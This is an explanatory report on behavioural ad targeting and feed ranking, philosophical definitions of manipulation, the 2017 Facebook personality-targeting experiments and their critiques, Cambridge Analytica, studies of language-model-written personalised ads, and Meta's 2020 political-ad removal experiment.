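# Behavioural targeting and personalised content: can they manipulate people, and how serious is the risk?

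## How targeting works and what counts as manipulation

Behavioural targeting uses data about what people have done, such as the pages they liked, the sites they visited or the things they bought, to choose who sees a message. Personalised content is a wider category that includes anything a company or campaign selects, ranks or writes for one person or one type of person. Shops, lenders, political campaigns and social networks use both, and advertising pays for most of the popular services on the internet.

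Search engines began by matching adverts to the words someone typed. Firms such as DoubleClick, which Google later bought, then followed individuals across many websites with cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser again. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) trace this history and ask when such advertising becomes manipulative. One of their cases is a Facebook strategy document that leaked in 2017. According to the Australian newspaper that obtained it, the company could work out from teenagers' posts and activity when they felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook replied that the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody used it to target adverts.

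### One advert, from the shop to the screen

Take a shop that sells running shoes and wants to advertise on Instagram, which belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook.

Data collection starts on the shop's website, where the shop installs a piece of Meta's code called a pixel. The pixel sends Meta a record of which visitors looked at which shoes. Meta's *Audiences Overview*, a guide for developers, lists other data an advertiser can send: records of actions in its app, visits to its physical stores and calls to customer service, as well as the names, email addresses and phone numbers in its customer files. Meta already holds a record of what the same people do on its own services.

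Profiling turns this record into predictions. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the current method. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, condenses a person's history, which may run to thousands of clicks, views and purchases, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Meta computes and stores the embedding in advance, without reference to any particular advert. When there is a chance to show an advert, a second, faster model combines the embedding with the person's recent activity and compares them with each candidate advert. The system can match someone with an advert for running shoes because their history resembles those of people who bought such shoes, even if nothing in their profile labels them a runner. Meta (2025) also trains its largest advertising model on ordinary activity as well as past reactions to adverts, so time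 spent looking at a friend's marathon photos may count.

Next the shop chooses an audience, the set of people who may see the advert. It can upload its customer list. Software first hashes the list, scrambling each address into a code, and Meta then matches the codes with its users. The people on the list get no notice of this, according to Meta's *Targeting by Customer Lists*. The shop can also ask for a lookalike audience, supplying its existing customers as a "seed" so that Meta can find similar users. Or it can set a few broad limits, such as a country and an age range, and leave the rest to Meta.

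Meta has been pushing advertisers towards this last option. Alston and Jain (2024), in *Expanding the availability of Advantage detailed targeting*, announced that for every type of campaign Meta's system could go beyond the interests an advertiser had picked if it predicted better results. A newer setting searches the widest audience it can within fixed limits, which Meta's *Advantage+ Audience* lists as location, minimum age, language and any people the advertiser has excluded. This setting is now on by default for new adverts unless the advertiser narrows the audience. The platform now does much of the selection, so the popular picture of a marketer picking out a small group of people by their traits is somewhat dated.

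An auction then decides which advert fills each free slot. Instagram scores every advert whose audience includes the user, based on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and a measure of the advert's quality, so the highest bid doesn't always win. In a simplified version that ignores quality, the score is the bid multiplied by the chance of a sale. If the shoe shop bids $20 per sale and the software estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the runner will buy, its advert scores 20 cents. If a watchmaker bids $30 but the chance is 1 in 200, its advert scores 15 cents, and the runner sees the shoe advert. The software then records whether the runner clicks, buys or hides the advert, and uses this to improve its next estimate.

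Since those estimates differ from person to person, the platform in effect chooses which members of the audience see the advert. To measure how much this matters, Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought over $8,500 of Facebook adverts for *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They gave different adverts the same target audience and the same bid. An advert about bodybuilding could still reach an audience more than 80% male, and one about cosmetics an audience more than 90% female. In another test, they made the pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square while the image data stayed in the file. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Viewers could not have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so software must have classified the image and steered the advert accordingly. This also complicates any experiment that compares two adverts, since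 each may reach different people. The platform's share in the choice has grown since 2019.

### Ranking a feed

A recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user, works in much the same way but without the bid. It gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching each one. It then weights each prediction by the kind of action, adds them up for each post, and sorts the posts by their totals.

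The weights a platform gives to different reactions greatly affect what it shows first. If a platform counts one reply as worth ten likes, a pleasant holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A provocative remark with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. The remark ranks higher, although fewer people would like it. Measured reactions like these are usually called engagement, and they record what people did. To learn whether people were glad of it afterwards, a platform has to ask them or find some other measure.

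The two pipelines are also drawing together. Meta plans a single engagement model that would rank ordinary posts and adverts alike.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

People influence one another all the time, and most of this influence is harmless. To distinguish its forms, Susser and colleagues imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late hours bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, because the staff see what she is doing and weigh it for themselves. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them by removing every acceptable alternative, though they still know what is happening and why they comply. If she has no authority to sack anyone, the threat is deceptive, and the staff base their choice on a false belief.

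Manipulators often deceive people, but they can also manipulate them with true statements. For example, someone who knows that their partner still feels guilty about something they did last week can accurately bring it up during an unrelated argument.

Nudging is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for any arrangement of choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or much altering its price, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Some nudges only inform, while others exploit known quirks of judgement. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. Defenders point out that a doctor has to present the figure in some way, just as a feed has to show its posts in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia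 of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) responds with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a particular way of ordering a feed can still be manipulative even though every feed needs some order.

Philosophers mostly use "persuasion" to mean influence through reasons. In experimental research, though, a persuasive effect is the average change in opinion or behaviour that a message causes, by whatever route, compared with no message. A large persuasive effect may therefore come from good arguments, manipulation or both.

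### Three accounts

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator changes someone's decision without their awareness, usually by finding and exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. Sunstein has objected that hiddenness is too vague a test, since it is unclear whether a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that people need only be able to rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can guess that the health authorities are using fear to get them to stop. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to move people from smoking to drinking, that assumption would be wrong and the influence would count as hidden.

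They also treat manipulation as a "success concept", meaning that someone has been manipulated only if the attempt affected their decision. Because success is hard to establish from outside, they mostly speak of manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate. They consider close targeting an aggravating factor because it fits the influence to the individual's own weak points. They also require intent, which makes their account hard to apply to feeds, where an engineer may set engagement as the goal without intending to influence anyone's choices. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition fits feeds better. He defines a manipulator as someone who influences others without caring whether the method shows them any real reason to act.

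Another philosopher, Robert Noggle, defined manipulation in a 1996 paper as the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of certain standards: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. On this "trickery" account, ordinary lying is one form of manipulation. But the account does not easily explain why most people would call nagging and emotional blackmail manipulative, since neither tricks anyone. In 2025 Noggle widened it to cover another kind of mistake, giving in to pressure or temptation against one's better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is still disputed whether pressure works through this kind of weakness of will.

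Susser and colleagues devised a case that shows the difference between hiding an influence and tricking someone. A man has decided he ought to drink less, and his friends secretly arrange for him to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol. He stays sober. He believes nothing false and does what he thinks best, but Susser and colleagues still call it manipulation because his friends steered him covertly. By Noggle's standards, it is hard to find a fault in the man's state of mind.

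In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, with subliminal messages at one end and a car advert showing a glamorous couple somewhere near the other. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement, so that a justified trick, such as one that saves a kidnap victim, would no longer count as manipulation. Sunstein's draft had already answered that the word refers to how much deliberation takes place, and that whether the influence was justified is a separate question. This resolves the kidnapping example but doesn't establish how much deliberation an impulse purchase deserves. Sunstein has since moved closer to the trickery view. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters'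 *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as "a form of trickery" that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. Yet he illustrated it with a guilt trip that hid nothing, telling the interviewer how sad he would be if readers disliked his book and adding that he had two children and two dogs.

### A runner, a borrower and a craving

Little about the running-shoe advert counts as manipulation under any of the accounts. The runner can see that it is an advert, can guess roughly why it appeared, and has time to compare prices. The advert creates no false belief. It also passes Susser and colleagues' test of reasonable assumptions, because the runner's guess is broadly correct. A strict reader of the hidden-influence view might object that few runners could name the data behind the advert, and Susser and colleagues do say that hiddenness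 is the only necessary condition. But their test is a better guide here than the strict reading, because if ignorance of the details were enough, nearly all targeted advertising would be manipulative and the word would no longer distinguish one targeted advert from another.

Suppose a lender shows someone an advert for a payday loan, a small, expensive loan until the next wages, on the day their bank balance reaches zero. Lenders cannot always time adverts this way. Since September 2025, Meta has been blocking uploaded and lookalike audiences that suggest a person's financial status. But a budgeting app that can see the balance can still time adverts to it on its own screen, and software that delivers adverts to likely applicants may well find people who are short of money even if nobody asked it to.

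On the hidden-influence view, this is clearly manipulative, because the lender has picked the borrower's weakest moment and the borrower does not know it. Susser and colleagues discuss a close parallel in which Uber urged drivers who were about to log off to reach some round sum in earnings first. They conclude that this is not a manipulative practice, even if drivers may feel it as one, because it is neither hidden nor much targeted. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly tied the sums to the drivers' bills falling due. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on the advert's content. An advert that feeds panic, or fixes attention on instant cash and away from the cost of repayment, induces a faulty state of mind, but one that plainly states the full cost to someone who needs the money for rent may induce no mistake, however calculated the timing. For Sunstein, it would depend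 on how much room to think the advert leaves. One of his examples is a credit card advertised with a low introductory rate and pictures of happy shoppers, and a loan available at one tap to an anxious person seems worse.

A delivery app shows the third advert on a Friday evening to a customer who is trying to give up drinking. It pictures a cold beer above a label that reads, "You are seeing this because you often order beer at this time." The advert triggers a craving even though the label fully discloses the targeting.

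The accounts disagree about this case. Susser and colleagues discuss a very similar one, in which friends show off fine martinis to someone who shouldn't drink. They deny that this is manipulation. In their view, the friends coerce a drinker who truly cannot resist, while a drinker who could resist but gives in has been persuaded by bad reasons and has still made their own choice. Under Noggle's later account, the advert is manipulative because it works by getting the customer to act against their own better judgement. It is probably also manipulative under Sunstein's 2015 account, since a craving leaves little room for reflection whether or not a label explains the targeting.

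The martini argument is the weakest part of the hidden-influence view. It treats temptations as either impossible to resist or leaving a person free, but most cravings make the worse choice more likely without making it certain. Knowing about an influence helps only if the knowledge gives a person some power over it. The definition also matters in practice, because an honest label on a beer advert cures the manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, but changes very little if it doesn't. It is more useful to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making, often while hidden. Lawmakers have written their own definitions.

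### Four questions for the evidence

Arguments about targeting tend to conflate four questions that can have different answers: whether the message works, whether tailoring makes it work better, whether people notice, and whether it harms them.

To find out whether a message works, researchers run a randomised experiment. They choose at random who sees the message, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and any later difference between them is due to the message or to chance. Without randomisation, comparing people who saw an advert with people who did not would be misleading, because platforms show adverts for shoes, for example, to people who were already likely to buy them.

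Suppose that 40% of people who see no message support a policy, compared with 44% of those who see the best generic message and 44.5% of those who see a version tailored to them. The persuasive effects are 4 and 4.5 percentage points (pp). The personalisation gain, which is the extra effect of the tailored message over the best single message for everyone, is 0.5 pp. Reporting only the 4.5 pp effect would be accurate but would omit that eight-ninths of it needed no personal data. The comparison has to be with the best generic message because, against a weak one that moved opinion by 2 pp, the same tailored message would appear to gain 2.5 pp. A gain of 0.5 pp can still matter, since it amounts to 5,000 people in an electorate of a million if the effect lasts until the vote.

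Small gains are also hard to detect. Researchers report a confidence interval around each estimate, a range that allows for chance differences between the groups. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in every 100 of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect. With 2,000 people in each group, the interval for the generic message in the example runs from about 0.9 to 7.1 pp, which excludes zero and is good evidence that the message works. The interval for the personalisation gain runs from about −2.6 to 3.6 pp, so tailoring might help, do nothing or backfire. To distinguish an estimated gain of half a point from zero, a study would need about 76,000 people per group, far more than most can recruit. When a study finds no significant gain from tailoring, the first thing to check is how large a gain it could have missed.

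Many studies measure opinion on a scale and report results in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 2.5 points is 0.1 SD. In a bell-shaped distribution, that shift would move someone from the exact middle to above about 54% of people.

Company figures often don't measure the effect of personalisation itself. Meta credits its recent modelling work with 6% more conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. These are relative increases, so 100 conversions on Instagram would become 106. They compare newer ranking software with older software, not personalised adverts with one good advert shown to everybody. They do show that better prediction from behaviour is still worth money to advertisers.

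Whether people notice targeting has to be measured separately, and there are several things they might notice. A user may know that a post is an advert but not that it is personalised, or know that it is personalised but not which fact about them prompted it. Instagram has a "Why you're seeing this ad" feature in a menu on each advert, but it helps only people who open it. It describes whom the advertiser wanted to reach, which is only part of the explanation when the platform does much of the choosing about who sees the advert.

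Harm is the furthest from what experiments usually record, because establishing it means comparing what the person did with what they would otherwise have done, and judging which was better for them. After the same click, the borrower may repay on time and avoid a costlier overdraft, or may still be paying interest a year later. Some harms are not financial. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that the deeper damage is to autonomy, people's ability to make decisions they can recognise as their own. On that view, even a manipulated customer who gets a good bargain has been harmed.

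## Facebook ads matched to personality, and Cambridge Analytica

Much of the fear about targeting rests on the idea that a company can infer someone's personality from their online activity and write adverts to suit it. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this on Facebook in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Their three campaigns reached about 3.7 million people, and adverts matched to personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than unmatched adverts. A few months later, a worldwide scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had bought personality scores for tens of millions of American voters, and the paper seemed to show that such methods worked.

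### From a Like to a personality

Matz and colleagues worked with two traits that psychologists often measure, extraversion and openness to experience. Extraverts seek company and excitement, while introverts are more reserved. People high in openness enjoy novelty and ideas, while people low in it prefer the familiar.

To link these traits to behaviour, the researchers used records from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave its users personality questionnaires between 2007 and 2012. For each Facebook page, they averaged the scores of the users who had liked it. People who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, and people who liked the science-fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverted. Facebook let advertisers target interests but not personality traits, so the researchers entered the pages most strongly associated with each trait as interests. They never saw any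 data about the individuals who received the adverts.

This profiling was crude because it relied on a single Like per person. In the first campaign, fans of the pages chosen to find extraverts scored on average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, but fans of the pages chosen to find introverts scored only 0.20 below it. Matz and colleagues argue that fuller profiles would work better and that their results are therefore conservative. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

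### Three campaigns

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40 for a week. Designers made five adverts for extraverts and five for introverts. Each set went to both groups, so about half the women saw adverts meant for their type and half saw the other set. The campaign reached 3,129,993 people and led to 390 purchases, or about 1.2 for every 10,000 people.

Matched adverts brought 238 purchases from 1,576,505 women, a rate of 1.51 per 10,000. Mismatched adverts brought 152 from 1,553,488, a rate of 0.98. The headline figure of 54% is the relative difference between these rates. The absolute difference was about half a purchase per 10,000 women, or one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 reached. The relative increase matters to a retailer, but it is also relevant to concerns about mass manipulation that more than 9,998 women in every 10,000 bought nothing,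 whichever kind of advert they saw.

The comparison also flatters matching, because the proper rival is the best single set of adverts sent to everyone. The published counts give these rates:

| Purchases per 10,000 women reached | Saw introverted adverts | Saw extraverted adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted audience | 1.59 | 0.81 |
| Extraverted audience | 1.14 | 1.44 |

The introverted adverts did better overall, at about 1.36 purchases per 10,000 across both audiences. Matching adverts to personality raised that to 1.51, a gain of about 0.15 per 10,000, or 11% instead of 54%. All of this gain came from the extraverted women, who made 117 purchases after the matched adverts and 90 after the mismatched ones. With so few purchases, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

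The second campaign advertised a crossword app in the United States for twelve days, with one advert for people high in openness and another for people low in it. It reached 84,176 people, of whom 500 installed the app. Matched adverts brought 66 installs per 10,000 people, compared with 51 for mismatched ones. Matching also raised clicks by 38%, which is the source of the "up to 40%" figure.

Almost all of the difference in installs came from the low-openness audience, which installed the app 96 times per 10,000 after the matched advert and 41 after the mismatched one. The high-openness audience did slightly better with the mismatched advert, at 54 per 10,000 against 48, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Showing everyone the low-openness advert would have produced at least as many installs as matching adverts to personality.

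For the third campaign, Matz and colleagues used an audience that a games company was already targeting, American women aged 35 and over who liked certain mobile games. The myPersonality records suggested that these women were fairly introverted, so copywriters replaced the company's usual text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The picture stayed the same. The new text brought 37 installs per 10,000 people, compared with 32 for the old one. Both versions went only to this audience, so the main comparison cannot show whether the new text did better because it suited introverts or because it appealed more to people in general. Matz and colleagues offer evidence in an appendix that general appeal does not explain the whole effect.

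None of the campaigns included a group that saw no advert, so the results show how the adverts compared with one another, but not how many of the buyers would have bought anyway.

### Who saw which advert

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic problem in a letter to the journal in 2018. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences and the adverts, but Facebook's delivery software selected which members of each audience saw them. Given the steering that Ali and colleagues later demonstrated, the women who saw matched adverts may already have differed from those who saw mismatched ones.

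To see how much this can matter, suppose an audience of introverts is half keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 4 per 10,000, and half occasional shoppers, who buy at a rate of 1 per 10,000. The choice of advert doesn't affect either rate. If each advert goes to 100,000 women chosen at random from this audience, it reaches 50,000 of each group and brings 20 + 5 = 25 sales.

Now suppose the software chooses who sees each advert. It shows the introverted advert to 80,000 keen shoppers and 20,000 occasional ones, and the extraverted advert to 40,000 keen shoppers and 60,000 occasional ones. The introverted advert brings 34 sales (32 from keen shoppers and 2 from occasional ones), and the extraverted advert brings 22 (16 and 6). The matched, introverted advert appears to sell 55% more, about the same gap as in the beauty campaign, even though its wording made no difference to anybody.

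Even with Facebook's own tool for comparing two adverts, the platform picks the users who see each advert according to the advert's content, so exposure is not random (*New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, 2024). Braun and Schwartz (2021) call this "divergent delivery".

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, in *Reply to Eckles et al*, agreed that delivery software could threaten the validity of field studies, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The pattern gives them some support. In the beauty campaign, each audience bought more after seeing adverts matched to its own personality, which could not happen just because the software showed one set of adverts to better customers. The software would have had to show the introverted adverts to the better customers among introverts, and likewise for extraverts.

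Software that learns separately who responds to each advert might show matched and mismatched adverts to different kinds of people. Two details in the published figures make this hard to rule out. In the beauty campaign, matching had no effect on clicks (the two kinds of advert drew 5,210 and 5,136), but 4.6% of people who clicked on a matched advert made a purchase, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. Matched adverts may have made people more willing to buy, but the people who clicked on them may also have been more likely to buy anyway. In the crossword campaign, nearly all of the effect came from the low-openness audience, where the matched advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926.

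The experiments cannot establish whether the message or the delivery produced the extra sales. An advertiser may not mind, because it pays for both together and only wants the sales. But the distinction matters for the fear that the 2017 paper inspired, which was about messages that play on a person's character.

Byron Sharp and colleagues instead questioned whether the method was worth its cost and trouble. In the beauty campaign, each purchase cost about £8.06 in advertising with matched adverts and £12.66 with mismatched ones. Matz and colleagues replied that the effects were robust, and their third campaign shows that a company can try the idea on an audience it already has by changing a line of text. But the saving in the beauty campaign was much smaller when matching is compared with the best single set of adverts. The introverted adverts alone cost about £8.91 per purchase, so matching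 saved about 85p on each, or around £200 over 238 purchases, and the retailer would have had to pay for a second set of designs out of that saving.

### What Cambridge Analytica did

Cambridge Analytica belonged to a British group called SCL and sold voter profiling to American campaigns. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated how it obtained its data, and *Opinion of the Commission*, by Phillips, set out the facts. The company was bankrupt by then and never answered the complaint, so the Commission treated the allegations as undisputed.

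In late 2013 or early 2014, people at the company learned of research at the University of Cambridge that predicted personality from Facebook Likes. Michal Kosinski, who worked on the 2017 experiments, had pioneered many of these techniques, but Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he teaches, says he never worked for Cambridge Analytica. The company turned to another Cambridge psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, who set up a firm to do the work and signed a contract in June 2014.

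Kogan's app paid Americans a few dollars to fill in a survey, and asked for access to their Facebook profiles. Half of them refused this access at first. Kogan and the company then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to a named profile.

At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would end this, but it gave existing apps another year, and Kogan adapted an app he already had. Through 250,000 to 270,000 American users, he collected the profiles of 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people worldwide.

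The friends had not taken the survey, so Kogan predicted their personalities from their Facebook Likes. He trained a model on the Likes and answers of people who had taken it, then applied the model to the friends' Likes. He generally wanted at least ten Likes before trusting a score. He and the company matched the results to electoral records by name, date of birth and location. This gave Cambridge Analytica files on about 30 million voters, listing each person's name, address, predicted personality traits, likely party and voting frequency.

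### What the regulator found

Cambridge Analytica boasted of having over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. *The Guardian*'s 2018 interview with Christopher Wylie, a former employee turned whistleblower, made the story widely known. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* repeats the interview's claim that the company had built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans.

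The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated the case for three years, examining 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that Cambridge Analytica's figure of 5,000 data points per person appeared to be an exaggeration. The company held a great deal of data, but much of it was commercially available, and the amount varied widely from person to person. One voter file had about 50 data points per person and one consumer file about 3,000. The personality data listed for September 2015 covered 30 million people, with ten data points each.

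The company's analysts used free, widely available software libraries and tested standard models to see which predicted best. The ICO found no proprietary technology in this work. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff doubted that the predictions were reliable and worried about what its leaders were telling the public.

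The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine whether specific data was used in a specific campaign. It also found that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the British referendum on leaving the EU beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party. Kogan's data could not have helped there, because the data he passed on was about American voters. The belief that the company swung the referendum has nevertheless persisted. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, still list the official Leave campaign among its clients. That campaign did hire AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm with close ties to SCL, but the ICO found that AggregateIQ used Facebook's standard targeting tools and data supplied by the campaign.

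Nobody has measured how many votes Cambridge Analytica changed, and the surviving records are unlikely to show it. Measuring the effect would have required a randomised experiment during the campaign, and because ballots are secret, even that would have had to rely on surveys or district-wide results. A later inquiry into the handling of data cannot replace such an experiment. A win or loss for one of the company's clients would not settle the question either, since other parts of the campaign could explain the result. Simchon and colleagues also accept that the company's actual impact is hard to establish. The lack of a figure does not prove that the effect was zero, but the doubtful predictions and the small gains in the 2017 experiments make a decisive effect unlikely.

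Cambridge Analytica's conduct was a scandal whether or not its targeting worked. The company obtained people's data with a false promise, and took the data of millions more who had never used the app. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and the Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on it for misleading users about their control over their personal information. Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, is disqualified from acting as a company director in Britain for seven years.

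### Later tests, with people and with language models

Later researchers moved from live Facebook campaigns to online surveys, where they could control who saw what. They also used language models for the slow work of writing a different version for each type of person.

Simchon and colleagues took ten real political adverts that had run on Facebook in Britain. They used software to score how strongly each text would appeal to people high in openness, asked participants to rate its persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and measured the participants' own openness. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, a mismatch of one standard deviation between person and advert lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08. They then had OpenAI's models rewrite adverts for high or low openness. With GPT-3, the same mismatch lowered the rating by 0.01, which narrowly missed statistical significance. With the early-2023 version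 of ChatGPT, it lowered the rating by 0.03, which was clearly different from zero but less than half the effect of the original adverts.

Simchon and colleagues call these effects small, but add that small effects can matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would "persuade" 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They count people as persuaded if they rate the advert above the middle of the scale. This doesn't show that matching could swing a close election, because people can find an advert persuasive without changing their minds or their vote. They defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are still a useful signal.

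*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence more favourable to personalisation. In seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, messages that ChatGPT had matched to psychological profiles were significantly more influential than its non-personalised ones. Comparing matched messages with generic ones is a better test than comparing them with mismatched ones, although a generic message is still easier to beat than the best one available.

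The trait also matters. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line adverts for an imaginary phone, some for people high in openness and some for people high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. Each of 400 people rated one advert, written either by the model or by a person. Those high in openness gave the model's openness advert 4.14 out of 5 for intention to buy, compared with 3.69 from everyone else. Those high in neuroticism gave the model's neuroticism advert 3.77, compared with 4.15 from everyone else, though this difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, because the most alarming predictions about psychological targeting concern adverts that exploit anxious people.

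The positive result for openness is less certain than it looks, because Meguellati and colleagues compared different people's ratings of the same advert, and people who enjoy novelty may simply like new phones more. When the adverts matched the audience's personality, those written by the model did about as well as those written by people. This matters mainly because an advertiser can now have hundreds of versions written for almost nothing.

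In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues used no personal data. They asked 800 people to choose between complete adverts, with pictures, that used general appeals such as expert approval or limited supply. Participants preferred the AI-generated advert 59% of the time. The two experiments used different measures, so they do not show that general appeals beat personality matching. They do suggest that language models help advertisers partly by writing better copy for everybody. Similarly, when Hackenburg and Margetts had a model tailor political messages to people's demographic details, the tailored messages were no more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they caution that newer models or other methods might do better.

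Adverts matched to personality appear to persuade people even when they know about the matching. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports three studies that again matched political adverts to openness. Participants who were warned still found the matched adverts more persuasive. If this holds outside surveys, labelling adverts that target someone's personality would make the influence less hidden but would not weaken it much.

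The 2017 result has held up only in part. Several experiments have now found that people respond somewhat better to messages that suit their openness, and Simchon and colleagues cite a review of hundreds of experiments on matching messages to people's motivations that found a modest average benefit (a correlation of 0.17). But none of these later studies reproduces the large relative gains in purchases with real buyers randomly assigned to adverts, and the original gains shrink or disappear when the matched adverts are compared with the best single advert. The language models in the personality studies are also several generations old, and their instructions described one trait rather than a whole person, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform with a detailed profile.

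## Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The personality campaigns compared adverts with one another, so they could not show what people would have done without adverts. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran an experiment that removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks. After the vote, they compared these users with others whose feeds still included political adverts. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found no detectable effect on people's political knowledge, their opinion of the candidates or whether they voted.

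Many people had expected otherwise. Digital adverts accounted for 18% of US political advertising spending in 2020, up from 2–3% in 2016. Twitter had stopped running political adverts because its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, thought they posed significant risks to politics. More than three-quarters of Americans said that platforms should not use people's data to target them.

### How the experiment worked

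Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users and 4.6 million Instagram users to take part. Those who agreed completed a survey, and the researchers then assigned them to groups at random. Of the 36,906 people in the Facebook analysis, 8,736 saw no political adverts from 24 September to 3 November, and 19,462 formed a control group with unchanged feeds. On Instagram, 10,716 of 25,925 people had their political adverts removed. The platform replaced each removed advert with the next one due to appear, so people saw as many adverts as before. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about advertising.

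A further 8,708 Facebook users had only "list-targeted" adverts removed. Campaigns target these using their own data, through uploaded lists of people, records of visitors to their websites, and lookalike audiences. Other adverts, some of them political, took their place. The average person in this group saw 10 political adverts a week instead of 23, and about one presidential advert every two weeks instead of nearly five a week. A legal limit on such targeting might have roughly this effect if campaigns did not adapt.

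NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed the participants again after the election. It also matched them with public records of voting and donations.

### Who saw the adverts

Campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Of the presidential adverts that Democrats saw, 92% favoured their own party, compared with 66% for Republicans, under the broader of two definitions of a presidential advert. Undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had made up their minds.

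The purpose of the adverts helps explain this. Of the presidential adverts in the Facebook control group's feeds, 46% asked for donations, 26% tried to persuade, 17% collected information such as contact details, and 5.5% sold merchandise. A party's supporters are the people most likely to donate to it. Persuasion was the most common aim of the adverts people saw from the other side.

Campaigns used lists to target 62% of all political adverts seen on Facebook and 73% to 90% of presidential ones, depending on the definition. Allcott and colleagues show that much of this targeting was meant to exclude people. Under the narrower definition, 78% of presidential adverts used an uploaded list to exclude people, and 35% used one to include them. A campaign might do this to avoid paying to reach people who have already signed up. Most political adverts also reached audiences that were fairly mixed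 by age and sex. This differs from the popular image of microtargeting, in which a campaign finds a few wavering voters and plays on their private fears.

### What the experiment could and could not rule out

Allcott and colleagues chose nine main outcomes in advance, and none showed a significant effect after they adjusted for the number of tests. Their confidence intervals exclude effects above 0.043 standard deviations (SD) on knowledge, polarisation, political participation and belief that the election was fair, and above 0.024 SD on people's view of Donald Trump. For comparison, college graduates in the control groups scored 0.67 SD higher on knowledge than non-graduates, and by one estimate Americans' hostility to the other party has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978.

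The limits are tight in both directions. The 0.043 SD limit applies to increases after the adverts were removed, and the intervals include slightly larger decreases, up to nearly 0.06 SD for knowledge. For polarisation, where the concern is that adverts increase it, the intervals exclude any harm above about 0.035 SD.

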